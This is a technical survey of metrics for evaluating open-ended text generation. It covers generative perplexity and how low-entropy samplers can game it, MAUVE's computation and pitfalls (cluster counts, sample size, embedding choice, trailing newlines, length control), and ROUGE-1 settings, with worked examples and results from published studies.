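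Models with lower perplexity on human text often also generate text that people rate more highly. Pillutla and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from the four sizes of GPT-2. With nucleus sampling, the larger models had both lower ε-perplexity and higher human ratings. But with ancestral sampling, raters slightly preferred GPT-2 Small's samples to GPT-2 Medium's, even though GPT-2 Medium predicted human text better, with an ε-perplexity of 14.6 against 19.4.

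These models all had the same training objective. Theis and colleagues warn that a correlation between likelihood and sample quality may disappear when models have different objectives. MixCE and EMO are different objectives from MLE, so when a researcher compares either with MLE, a gain or loss in test-set perplexity is weak evidence about sample quality.

### Generative perplexity

Generative perplexity applies the same formula to generated text, with a scoring model R in place of the model under test:

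GenPPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln R(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) )

Here x is a generated text of n tokens, and papers average the logarithms over many such texts before taking the exponential. GPT-2 Large is the usual scoring model. If it gives the four tokens of a generated text probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, their product is 0.0003 and the perplexity is 7.60. If the text had repeated a phrase and GPT-2 Large had given each token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would have been 1.11.

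Diffusion researchers rely on this score because it can be computed from samples alone. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) follows common practice by reporting it under GPT-2 Large together with a measure of how varied each text is. The second measure is necessary because repetitive text can also get a low score.

### Entropy as part of the score

The reason appears when the average negative log-probability is split into two parts. Let Q be the distribution that the samples come from, which with any decoder other than ancestral sampling means the altered distribution. Adding and subtracting ln Q(x) gives

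−Σ Q(x) ln R(x) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / R(x)] − Σ Q(x) ln Q(x)

The first term on the right is KL(Q‖R), and the second, with its minus sign, is the entropy H(Q). For texts of n tokens, therefore,

ln GenPPL = [ KL(Q‖R) + H(Q) ] / n

The logarithm of test-set perplexity is likewise the sum of KL(P‖Q) and H(P), but H(P) is the same for every model, while the H(Q) term in generative perplexity depends on the model under test. A model can therefore lower its generative perplexity by generating less varied text, without getting any closer to R.

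In the ferry example, if the scoring model R matches the original human distribution exactly, it gives "dawn" a probability of 40 percent.

| Source of the samples | KL(Q‖R) | H(Q) | GenPPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of R | 0 | 1.31 | 3.72 |
| Ferry model, ancestral sampling | 0.08 | 1.33 | 4.10 |
| Ferry model, nucleus, p = 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 3.02 |
| Ferry model, temperature 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 2.93 |
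| Ferry model, greedy | 0.92 | 0 | 2.50 |

Generative perplexity improves at every step from ancestral sampling to greedy decoding, while the samples move further from the scoring model R. Greedy decoding even scores better than a perfect copy of R. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) proves that, in general, a sampler that always produces R's single most probable text gets the lowest possible score. That score is strictly lower than a perfect copy's unless R assigns all texts the same probability.

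Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out that if KL(Q‖R) stays fixed, lowering the entropy by δ nats per token divides generative perplexity by e^δ. A reduction of 0.1 nats therefore lowers perplexity by about 9.5 percent, an improvement as large as papers often report for a new method.

KL(Q‖R) is a reverse divergence, so it does not penalize a model for leaving out whole kinds of text. It also measures distance from the scoring model rather than from human writing. Pynadath and colleagues defend GPT-2 Large as a stand-in for the human distribution on OpenWebText because that dataset reproduces the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. This defense is weaker for stories or other kinds of text.

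Pillutla and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to score its own ancestral samples, so Q and R were the same distribution and the divergence between them was zero. The samples still had a generative perplexity of 30.1, compared with 12.6 for human text.

### Unigram entropy in place of H(Q)

Subtracting H(Q) from the cross-entropy of generated text under the scoring model R gives the divergence KL(Q‖R). H(Q) can be estimated for an autoregressive model because the probability of each generated text can be computed from the model. The average of −ln Q(x) over ancestral samples is an unbiased estimate of H(Q). If samples average 3.2 nats per token under the model itself and 3.6 under a scoring model with the same tokenizer, KL(Q‖R) is about 0.4 nats per token. The calculation also works for nucleus sampling, with the truncated and rescaled probabilities as Q.

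Diffusion models generally cannot supply an exact Q(x), and there are too many possible texts to estimate the entropy from the samples alone. Most diffusion papers report unigram entropy instead. It comes from the frequencies of the tokens within one generated text, averaged over texts:

H_uni = −Σ f(v) ln f(v)

Here f(v) is the share of the text's tokens that are token v. If each word is one token, "the ferry left and the ferry came back" has two words that appear twice and four that appear once, which gives 1.73 nats. Shuffling the words doesn't change the value.

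Unigram entropy ignores context, so it is much larger than the entropy in the formula. Pynadath and colleagues measured an average unigram entropy of 5.43 nats on human text from OpenWebText. They also cite a perplexity of 17.54 for an autoregressive model on that dataset, which corresponds to a cross-entropy of 2.86 nats per token. Cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy, so the true entropy of the human text is at most about 2.86 nats per token. Putting 5.43 into the formula would give human text a KL divergence of 2.86 − 5.43 = −2.57 nats, which is impossible because KL divergence cannot be negative.

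Pynadath and colleagues use unigram entropy only to rank models. They argue that it approximates the average entropy of the tokens at each position, and that the sum of these position entropies is an upper bound on the entropy of the whole text. A model with lower unigram entropy should therefore usually have lower total entropy. A model with both lower generative perplexity and higher unigram entropy than another should then be closer to the scoring model.

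But an upper limit does not determine the order of the quantities below it. Franca and Tong give an example with two samplers that need no training. One draws every token independently from a list of common tokens. The other draws the first half of a text the same way, then repeats it as the second half. Each position, taken alone, has the same entropy under both samplers, but the copying sampler has half the total entropy.

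The approximation fails when a model produces the same text in every sample. Another of Franca and Tong's samplers repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order, so its samples are all identical. Its total entropy is zero, but its unigram entropy is 5.93 nats, above the 5.48 of human text. Its generative perplexity is 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters.

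Jiang and colleagues obtained similar results by rearranging real text. They built collections of 512 texts from OpenWebText passages, each 1,024 tokens long, and scored them with GPT-2 Large.

| Collection | GenPPL | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real passages | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One passage copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| Different passages, each repeated within its text | 4.63 | 5.264 |
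| Fragments of unrelated passages joined together | 11.51 | 5.596 |
| Mixture of repetitive and randomly joined texts | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The copied passage and the joined fragments score better than real text on both measures. The mixture almost matches real text on entropy because its repetitive texts are below the human average and its joined texts are above it. Scoring each text separately would reveal both the mixture and the copied passage. The mixture's repetitive texts have a generative perplexity of 4.14 and its joined texts 22.16, while all 512 copies of the passage have identical scores. Computing the entropy at each position across samples also reveals the copying, because each position holds the same token in every sample.

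Trained models show milder versions of these faults. *UNIFUSION* (2026) describes samples from the masked diffusion model SEDD as repetitive, at a generative perplexity of 60.0 and a unigram entropy of 5.01. Samples from DiffuGPT, another diffusion model, looked like noise at 494.5 and 5.51. The paper's own model scored 97.8 and 5.26. Its perplexity is worse than SEDD's but its entropy is higher, so the two scores don't show which of these models is closer to the scoring model. To handle such cases, Pynadath and colleagues compare models over a range of temperatures, because a small change in temperature can reverse a ranking.

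Unigram entropy also depends on length. For a text of n tokens, it is at most ln n, which is 6.93 nats for 1,024 tokens and 4.38 for 80. An 80-token continuation therefore cannot reach the human average of 5.4 from long passages, so researchers need to compare it with human continuations of the same length.

### Distance from human perplexity

Many diffusion papers treat lower generative perplexity as better. One is *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which trains diffusion models to imitate an autoregressive one. Adding a decoder that uses a small autoregressive model to check proposed tokens lowered the diffusion model's generative perplexity from 67.6 to 49.3, but MAUVE worsened slightly, from 0.264 to 0.255.

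An older convention is to score human and generated text with the same model and treat generated text as best when its perplexity is closest to that of the human text. The reference value is the scoring model's test-set perplexity. Pillutla and colleagues used this method in 2021 for GPT-2 XL, with 35-token prefixes from web pages and texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The human text had a perplexity of 12.60.

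| Decoder | GenPPL | Gap from human text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.28 | 11.3 |
| Ancestral sampling | 31.89 | 19.3 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 14.14 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial | 12.55 | 0.05 |

Ranking decoding methods by the size of the perplexity gap correctly puts nucleus sampling ahead of ancestral sampling, as human raters did. It also puts greedy decoding ahead of ancestral sampling, although 86 percent of the greedy texts ended in repetition. If a paper reports only the size of the gap, readers can't tell that greedy text is far too predictable and ancestral text is too unpredictable.

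Pillutla and colleagues built the adversarial decoder to produce bad text with a good perplexity score. It picks the first 15 percent of the tokens at random, then chooses each remaining token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The scoring model assigns very low probability to the random tokens, so the decoder compensates with very predictable ones. The resulting text is unintelligible and scores only 0.06 out of 1 on MAUVE, but its perplexity matches that of human text almost perfectly, more closely than any ordinary decoder's.

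No ordinary decoder is designed to target the average in this way, and the gap is somewhat informative about real systems. Across eight combinations of GPT-2 size and decoder, the ranking by gap had a correlation of 0.81 with raters' ranking of how human the text seemed. The gap was less reliable for close comparisons. With nucleus sampling, it was 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 1.5 for GPT-2 XL, but raters preferred the XL model.

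The human reference value also changes with the kind of text. Under GPT-2 Large, Pillutla and colleagues found values of 12.6 for web pages, 15.4 for news and 19.7 for stories. A generative perplexity of 16 would be too high for web pages and too low for stories. If a paper gives no human value for its own dataset, readers cannot tell whether its model's perplexity is too high or too low.

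## MAUVE: how it is computed and what can distort it

MAUVE sorts human and generated texts into groups and compares how often each group occurs in the two sets. The score is at most 1, and it falls if a model writes things people would not or fails to write things they would.

### From texts to histograms

The calculation starts with several thousand texts each from humans and the model. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 of each in their 2021 study. Each generated text consisted of the human prefix and the model's continuation.

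A language model, by default GPT-2 Large, turns each text into a vector. This vector is the model's hidden state at the last token, the list of numbers it would use to predict the next token. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the last token can depend on the whole text.

The k-means algorithm then sorts all 10,000 vectors into 500 clusters. It starts with 500 center points, assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The human and generated texts share these clusters, so the two sets can be compared cluster by cluster. If a cluster holds 12 human texts and 6 generated ones, it contains 0.0024 of the human set (12 / 5,000) and 0.0012 of the generated set (6 / 5,000). The 500 shares for each set form a histogram, and MAUVE uses the two histograms in place of P and Q.

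### The divergence curve

A direct comparison of the histograms would often fail. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if even one cluster contains human texts but no generated ones, and KL(Q‖P) is infinite in the opposite case. MAUVE instead compares each histogram with a mixture of the two:

R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

For any λ between 0 and 1, the mixture gives some probability to every cluster that P or Q uses, so both divergences are finite. KL(Q‖R_λ) is large when the model often writes texts that are rare among human ones, and KL(P‖R_λ) is large when it misses human texts. An exponential turns each divergence into a coordinate between 0 and 1:

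x = exp(−c · KL(Q‖R_λ))

y = exp(−c · KL(P‖R_λ))

The scaling constant c is 5 by default. Suppose there are only two clusters, with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.75, 0.25). At λ = 1/2, the mixture is (0.625, 0.375), and the divergences are

KL(Q‖R) = 0.75 ln(0.75 / 0.625) + 0.25 ln(0.25 / 0.375) = 0.0354

KL(P‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.625) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.375) = 0.0323

Multiplying by −5 and taking exponentials gives the point (0.84, 0.85). Other values of λ give the rest of the curve:

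| λ | Mixture | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | (0.69, 0.31) | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | (0.625, 0.375) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Near 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.52 | 1.00 |

MAUVE is the area under this curve once straight lines extend it to the two axes. Here the area is about 0.94.

If the two histograms are identical, both divergences are zero for every λ and the area is 1. If they have no clusters in common, KL(P‖R_λ) is −ln λ, so y is λ⁵ and x is (1 − λ)⁵. The area under that curve is 1/252, or about 0.004, which is the lowest possible score when c is 5. The sampler that Franca and Tong built to list the 400 most common tokens in order gets this minimum score, even though its generative perplexity is as good as a trained model's.

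A larger c lowers every score that is below 1. In the two-cluster example, the middle point would be (0.97, 0.97) with c = 1 and (0.70, 0.72) with c = 10. Pillutla and colleagues state that c never changes the order of the models. This is true when one model's curve lies entirely above the other's, but if the curves cross, a different c can change which area is larger. They found crossing curves with the smallest version of Grover, a model that writes news articles. Nucleus sampling produced slightly less text unlike human writing than ancestral sampling did, but it missed more of the human text. The scores were 0.701 and 0.700, too close for the order to mean much at any value of c.

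### Default settings

The software package that Pillutla and colleagues maintain follows the settings of their 2021 study.

| Setting | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per side | A few thousand, ideally 5,000 | Small samples raise the score and make it less stable |
| Text vector | Last hidden state of GPT-2 Large | It reflects the whole text, and other large models gave similar rankings |
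| Dimension reduction | Keep 90% of the variance, then scale vectors to length 1 | k-means has fewer dimensions to handle |
| Number of clusters | One tenth of the texts per side | Too few clusters push all scores toward 1, and too many push them toward 0 |
| k-means restarts | 5, keeping the best | The result depends on the starting centers |
| Scaling constant c | 5 | Both good and very bad text get readable scores |

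With 5,000 texts per side, MAUVE scores bunched near 1 with fewer than about 100 clusters and near 0 with more than about 2,000. But the order of the models hardly changed, and rankings with 100 to 5,000 clusters had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the ranking at 500.

The package's documentation recommends MAUVE for comparing models under identical settings and warns that the absolute score means less. It suggests raising c if every model scores around 0.99 and lowering it if every model scores below 0.4. A researcher who changes c must recompute all the scores, including any taken from earlier papers.

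### Agreement with human raters

To validate the score, Pillutla and colleagues compared it with human judgments of web text. They used human text and the four sizes of GPT-2, each with ancestral and nucleus sampling, for a total of nine sources. For each of the 36 pairs of sources, they collected 90 ratings from a pool of 214 crowdworkers. A rater saw a 35-token prefix with two continuations and judged which was more interesting, which made more sense and which was more likely to have been written by a person. The texts were 200 to 256 tokens long, and the researchers excluded prefixes that were not well-formed sentences.

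They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each setting so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one setting to the other. Human text scored 47.3 on human-likeness and the best machine setting scored 15.7, so the fitted model predicts that raters would choose the human text over the machine text 58 percent of the time.

| GPT-2 size and decoder | Human-likeness | MAUVE |
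|---|---|---|
| XL, nucleus | 15.7 | 0.940 |
| Large, nucleus | 12.6 | 0.936 |
| XL, ancestral | 9.0 | 0.882 |
| Medium, nucleus | −3.4 | 0.915 |
| Large, ancestral | −6.9 | 0.845 |
| Small, nucleus | −15.8 | 0.878 |
| Small, ancestral | −27.5 | 0.589 |
| Medium, ancestral | −30.8 | 0.373 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the gap in generative perplexity. MAUVE's correlation is lower for the other two questions but still higher than generative perplexity's: 0.86 for how sensible the text was and 0.81 for how interesting it was.

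These correlations rest on only eight settings. MAUVE's correlation of 0.95 means that it swaps two neighboring pairs in the raters' ranking and otherwise matches it. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.99 for MAUVE and 0.25 to 0.96 for generative perplexity, so the study is weak evidence that one metric is better than the other. Even these intervals assume that the settings are independent, but all eight come from one family of models.

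In both reversals, MAUVE ranks a smaller model with nucleus sampling above a larger model with ancestral sampling (GPT-2 Medium above GPT-2 XL, and GPT-2 Small above GPT-2 Large), but raters preferred the larger model. MAUVE may therefore penalize the faults of ancestral samples more than readers do, which matters for a protocol that relies on such samples.

The study also provides little evidence on how well MAUVE compares training objectives, because all the models had the same one. Zhang and colleagues provide a small test of this, in which raters compared ancestral samples from two copies of GPT-2 Large, one trained with MLE and the other with MixCE. MixCE had the higher MAUVE score on all three datasets. Raters also preferred its text for Wikipedia articles and web pages, but for Reddit stories they chose MixCE's text 111 times and MLE's 119 times, although MixCE's MAUVE score was 0.94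 and MLE's was 0.87.

### What the clusters capture

MAUVE's agreement with raters could come from the divergence curve or from the clusters. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, separated the two. They generated text with the same eight GPT-2 settings and reused the 2021 ratings. They calculated several divergences, including both KL divergences and the area under MAUVE's curve, once from clusters and once from the probabilities that simple 5-gram models gave to whole texts.

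Every divergence agreed better with the raters when it was computed from clusters. Among the cluster-based measures, the reverse KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the distances of P and Q from their midpoint, agreed slightly better with the raters than MAUVE's area did. The clusters therefore account for most of MAUVE's success. In their 2023 follow-up, Pillutla and colleagues likewise found that every measure they built from this family of divergences ranked the models identically.

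The clusters are nevertheless a poor approximation of the distributions over texts. Pimentel and colleagues found that the cluster-based probability of a text was negatively correlated with the probability that GPT-2 actually gave it. They also show that the divergence between texts splits into two parts:

KL between texts = KL between clusters + KL within clusters

MAUVE ignores how texts are distributed within each cluster. A model that had memorized one text from each of the 500 clusters, and produced each text as often as human texts fall in its cluster, would get a perfect score.

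To test which differences the clusters capture, Pimentel and colleagues compared 2,500 human articles with 2,500 others that they had altered. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. The cluster-based measures even scored these altered articles as closer to human text than the output of GPT-2 XL. Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect, even though the remaining text was undamaged. Shuffling the words, removing all common function words, or combining the first half of one article with the second half of another made the scores clearly worse.

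MAUVE is therefore sensitive to word order and coherence, but it can miss obvious grammatical errors. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this may be suitable for evaluating strong models, which rarely make such errors. A small model sampled without truncation makes them more often, so researchers who use MAUVE on ancestral samples should also read some of the samples.

The clusters also depend heavily on the model that produces the vectors. Pillutla and colleagues report that most language models work, including the one that generated the text. They say GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, works too. Methods that compare strings of characters directly failed to show expected differences, such as the advantage of larger models.

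The follow-up also tested alternatives to clustering. One estimated the ratio of P to Q from each text's nearest neighbors, and another trained a classifier to tell human from generated text. Both agreed with human ratings but were slightly worse at picking good decoder settings. A third assumed the vectors followed normal distributions and worked only after the number of dimensions was drastically reduced. The researchers therefore kept k-means clustering as the default.

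### Sample size and the number of clusters

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because two samples from the same distribution fill the clusters slightly differently. With k clusters and n texts per side, chance alone makes the KL divergence between the histograms about k/n. Under the default rule this is 0.1, which lowers MAUVE to about 0.97. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.96 to 0.97 when they compared two random sets of human passages. A score of 0.95 may therefore be close to the practical maximum, which a paper can show by reporting the score of one human set against another.

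With the default rule, small samples push scores up. The rule gives 50 clusters for 500 texts per side and 500 clusters for 5,000. The ratio k/n is the same, so chance differences matter equally in both cases, but 50 broad clusters merge kinds of text that 500 would separate. Merging clusters never increases the divergence. The demonstration in Pillutla and colleagues' package uses 100 human texts and 100 from GPT-2 XL and prints a score of 0.9917, higher than two large sets of human text would get.

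MAUVE can also be biased downward when there are too few texts for the number of clusters. With 500 clusters and only 1,000 texts per side, a cluster contains two human texts on average, and about 14 percent of clusters contain none by chance. The histograms then look more different than the distributions are, and the score falls. Pillutla and colleagues proved a similar trade-off for a closely related measure. With k clusters and n texts per side, one part of its error grows with k/n and another shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Their package offers a smoothed version of MAUVE, which adds a small constant to every cluster's count to reduce the effect of empty clusters.

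Even 5,000 texts may not be enough for a stable absolute score. *SOL* (2026) tested one diffusion model on one dataset and found that the score under the default rule was still changing at that size. Many current papers use fewer. Franca and Tong used 1,024 texts from each model, and *AURORA-LM* (2026), which presents another diffusion model, used 1,000 generated and 1,000 reference texts for each of five seeds. Averaging over seeds reduces random variation but does not remove a bias that all the runs share.

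### The same model under different settings

Published MAUVE scores for ELF-B, a diffusion model that works with continuous vectors, vary considerably with the settings. *ELF* (2026), which introduced the model, reports 0.827 with 32 sampling steps, using vectors from ModernBERT-large, a newer language model, to compare about 5,120 generated texts with one million human ones. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) reports 0.73 for the same model at 32 steps but 0.89 at 64, which is higher than the original paper's best score at any number of steps. *AURORA-LM* reports 0.768 after cutting every text to 768 tokens, and warns that this score is not comparable even with the others in the same paper, because the human texts and the cutoff differ.

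The scores for MDLM, the masked diffusion model discussed earlier, are much further apart. Franca and Tong measured 0.827 with 1,024 sampling steps. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports about 0.01 for MDLM with 96 to 768 steps and 5,000 texts per side. The extra steps are unlikely to explain the gap, since going from 96 to 768 made no real difference. A score of 0.01 is close to the minimum of 0.004, so the human and generated texts have almost no clusters in common. A difference in formatting between the two sets could cause this. The paper's own method scores between 0.011 and 0.014, but an advantage of a few thousandths so close to the minimum is weak evidence of better text.

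The choice of embedding model can also change scores a lot. In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues replaced GPT-2 Large with RoBERTa, which processes text in both directions, and cut the texts to 256 tokens to fit it. The score of GPT-2 Small under ancestral sampling fell from 0.589 to 0.174, while that of GPT-2 XL under nucleus sampling rose only from 0.940 to 0.947. The model rankings were still almost identical, with a correlation of 0.993 between the two sets of scores.

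That agreement came from 12 settings that included greedy decoding, whose repetitive output is easy to rank last. Systems of more similar quality are harder to rank. Franca and Tong found that, with the same embedding model, MAUVE and three other ways of comparing the vectors produced almost the same ranking of recent diffusion models. When they changed the embedding model, one system dropped from second place to ninth.

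*ACTG-ARL* (2025), a paper on generating synthetic text that protects private data, describes two related mistakes in published work. Some researchers used embedding models that process at most 75 to 256 tokens by default, so their scores reflected only the opening of each longer text. Weaker embedding models also gave the same synthetic dataset higher scores because they missed differences that a stronger model could detect.

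GPT-2's last hidden state has the opposite weakness, because it reflects the end of a text much more than the beginning. When *SOL* replaced tokens at the start of texts with random ones, MAUVE did not detect the damage. Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens helped, but that version of the score soon stopped changing as the damage increased. In the prefix protocol, the first tokens come from the human text, but an error early in a long continuation could still have little effect on the score.

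### Newlines, length and truncation

The weight on the last token makes MAUVE very sensitive to how texts end. Zhang and colleagues compared a set of texts with a copy in which every text ended with one extra newline. The score should have been almost 1, but it was below 0.01. Removing the last few tokens of every text had the same effect.

A likely explanation is that GPT-2's hidden state after a newline differs from its state after a period, because different tokens tend to follow each. If every text in one set ends with a newline and none in the other does, k-means can separate the sets almost perfectly. The two histograms then share almost no clusters, and the score falls close to its minimum.

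Code can create such a difference by accident. A script might strip trailing spaces from the generated texts but not from the human ones, or keep the newline that separates articles in a data file. Human texts may also end with a complete sentence while the generated ones stop at a token limit. A researcher can check for these differences by printing the last ten tokens of a few dozen texts from each set.

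Cutting all the texts to the same length can introduce a new bias if the cuts are uneven. Zhang and colleagues took texts from two systems and cut the longer text in each matching pair to the length of the shorter one, leaving the human texts whole. The system that lost less text got a much higher score. More of its texts kept their natural endings, as the human texts did, which gave it an advantage unrelated to quality.

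Diffusion models raise the same problem because some fill the available space and others stop early. In *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding*, two versions of ELF averaged about 1,017 tokens out of a possible 1,024, while MDLM averaged 733 and another diffusion model 752. The paper therefore compares these four models on a common window of 512 tokens. *AURORA-LM* dropped texts shorter than 768 tokens before scoring ELF-B and cut the rest to their first 768 tokens. This filter makes the endings comparable but hides a model's tendency to stop too soon, so a paper that uses it should report how many texts it removed.

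### Controlled MAUVE

Zhang and colleagues designed a version of the score that removes differences in length and endings. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a fragment length L, such as 100 tokens.
2. Pick a random text and a random starting point that leaves at least L tokens, and keep the next L tokens.
3. Repeat until there are 10,000 fragments from the human texts and 10,000 from the generated ones.
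4. Calculate MAUVE between the two sets of fragments.

All the fragments have the same length, and both sets begin and end at arbitrary points. The change had a large effect on the results for Wikipedia articles under ancestral sampling:

| GPT-2 size | MLE, ordinary | MixCE, ordinary | MLE, controlled | MixCE, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
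| Large | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

MixCE's large advantage disappears in all three sizes. For comparison, two sets of human fragments score 0.97 on this dataset.

Length alone does not explain the ordinary scores. Human articles averaged 124.5 words, while the large model's texts averaged 114.8 with MLE and 89.0 with MixCE. MixCE scored higher even though its average length was further from the human one. Some other property of whole texts must have separated MLE's output from human writing, possibly the way the texts ended.

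The controlled score has its own weakness, since it can fail to reflect differences that readers notice. The two large models' Wikipedia text received equal controlled scores, but raters who compared passages of similar length preferred MixCE's 135 times and MLE's 85 times, with 95 ties. A 100-token fragment may be too short to show a passage drifting off topic or contradicting itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the controls may have weakened MAUVE's ability to distinguish model text from human text.

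Results with longer fragments support this explanation. On web pages, the medium-sized MixCE model led 0.95 to 0.93 with 100-token fragments and 0.94 to 0.90 with 300-token fragments. The Wikipedia texts were too short to provide enough fragments of even 200 tokens.

Controlling for length also discards some of what the model has learned, because the length of its texts is part of Q. A good report therefore gives the ordinary score, the controlled score and the average lengths. If a new training method does better only on the ordinary score, the researcher should check length, endings and formatting before concluding that the method improves the writing.

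### Critiques and replacements from 2026

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) cuts the same documents to several lengths to test whether MAUVE can rank current models. The paper's expected order is human text highest, then autoregressive models, then diffusion models. MAUVE did not produce this order at any of the lengths, while the paper's own measure, CHORD, produced it at all of them.

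This result is only limited evidence against MAUVE. Each comparison used sets of about 500 texts, a tenth of the recommended number, which gives only 50 clusters. The expected order is also an assumption about the models, and a measure designed to produce that order has an advantage in the test. The result does show that MAUVE is unreliable at this sample size, which some researchers use.

*SOL* replaces the clusters with a sliced Wasserstein distance. This method projects the data onto many lines and measures how far the values from one set would have to move to match those from the other. The new measure doesn't require choosing a number of clusters, and it registered the random tokens that MAUVE had missed at the start of texts.

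Franca and Tong remove the embedding model as well. They fit one compression program to human text and another to generated text, then measure how many extra bits each program needs to encode text from the other set. The extra bits for human text show whether the language model covers human writing, and those for generated text show whether its output resembles human writing. The compression programs use only a limited stretch of preceding text, so this measure could miss a contradiction between distant paragraphs.

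Franca and Tong's benchmark gives some support to MAUVE. The four samplers they built to produce meaningless text with good generative perplexity all scored 0.010 or less. A trained diffusion model whose samples were very similar to one another also scored low, at 0.307, although its generative perplexity of 19.3 was the best of any trained model. But the ranking of the best models depended on the measure. An autoregressive model had the highest MAUVE score, 0.925, ahead of the diffusion model Plaid at 0.896, while Plaid ranked first on the compression measure. Franca and Tong therefore recommend keeping MAUVE and reporting it with measures that use other representations of the text.

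## ROUGE-1 when many continuations would be acceptable

MAUVE compares two sets of texts and does not score individual continuations. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a continuation shares with the reference, which in this protocol is the human continuation of the same prefix. Researchers report the average over all prefixes.

### Precision, recall and F1

For each word w, let c_w be the number of times it occurs in the generated continuation and r_w the number of times it occurs in the reference. The number of matches is

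m = Σ min(c_w, r_w)

Taking the smaller count is called clipping. It means that a continuation gains nothing by repeating a word more often than the reference does. If the continuation has C words and the reference has R, then

Precision = m / C

Recall = m / R

F1 = 2m / (C + R)

Suppose a human author continued "The ferry left the harbour at" with "dawn and reached the island before the storm", and a model wrote "noon and crossed the bay to the north of the islands". The reference has 8 words and the model's continuation has 11. "And" matches once. "The" occurs three times in the continuation but only twice in the reference, so it matches twice. With three matches, precision is 3/11 or 0.27, recall is 3/8 or 0.38, and F1 is 6/19 or 0.32.

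The model's continuation is perfectly sensible, yet every match is a function word. Shuffling its words would leave all three scores unchanged.

Lin (2004) defined ROUGE-1 as recall, and Ren and colleagues also describe it as a measure of recall in the EMO paper. Adding words to a continuation can raise recall but never lower it, so a model that writes longer texts has an advantage. F1 reduces this advantage because extra words also increase its denominator. A paper that reports a single ROUGE-1 number needs to state whether it is recall, precision or F1.

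### Software settings

Packages differ in how they split text into words and which words they treat as equal. Stemming cuts off endings, so that "islands" matches "island". Some researchers also remove stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". These choices change the F1 of the ferry example considerably:

| Setting | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All words, no stemming | 3 | 0.32 |
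| All words, stemming | 4 | 0.42 |
| Each distinct word counted once | 2 | 0.25 |
| Stopwords removed, no stemming | 0 | 0 |
| Stopwords removed, stemming | 1 | 0.22 |

Google's rouge-score package converts text to lower case, replaces punctuation with spaces, and stems words only if the user asks for it. The Python package rouge keeps capital letters and by default counts each distinct word once. Code that splits text only at spaces treats "storm" and "storm." as different words. Comparing GPT-2's tokens instead of words also changes the scores, because two different words can share a token.

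Including the prefix causes a larger error. Suppose a 60-word continuation and a 60-word reference have 18 matches, for an F1 of 0.30. If the code leaves the same 20-word prefix on both texts, there are at least 38 matches in 80 words, and F1 rises to at least 0.475. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same data, package, settings and span of text.

### From summaries to open-ended text

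Lin developed ROUGE for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization evaluations sponsored by the US standards agency NIST. Even a simple human evaluation at DUC's scale would have taken more than 3,000 hours. To test the score, Lin compared each system's average ROUGE with its average rating from human judges.

For 100-word summaries of single documents, with one reference each, ROUGE-1 had a correlation with the judges of 0.76 on the 2001 data and 0.98 on the 2002 data. It did worse on 100-word summaries of several documents at once:

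| DUC year | ROUGE-1, all words | ROUGE-1, stopwords removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 2002 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 2003 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Lin suggests the lower correlations may come from the small number of summaries, about 30 per system in 2001 and 2003. Writers may also have more freedom to choose what to include when they summarize several documents, so common words would make up a larger share of the matches. The improvement from removing stopwords fits this explanation.

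Even the high correlations are limited evidence of quality, because the judges rated how much of one human summary's content each system covered, which is itself a measure of overlap with a reference. Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, says he knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice.

Even for summaries, replacing one human reference with another can change how systems rank. A single reference is much less suitable for judging open-ended text. For the earlier news story about Hillary Clinton, a well-written continuation about a speech in Arkansas would get a low score because it would share few content words with the reporter's text.

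Averaging over thousands of prefixes removes much of this noise. If each reference is a random draw from the human distribution P, the average is an unbiased estimate of the expected overlap between the model's texts and human ones.

### Checking that a continuation follows its prefix

ROUGE-1 takes little compute because it requires only word counts and no scoring or embedding model. Unlike MAUVE, it also compares each continuation with a text that follows the same prefix.

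A model that ignored its prefixes and wrote fluent news stories on random subjects could still get a high MAUVE score, because its outputs as a set would resemble human news and the text vectors reflect little of the prefix. Its ROUGE-1 score would fall because the names and topic words would no longer match the reference.

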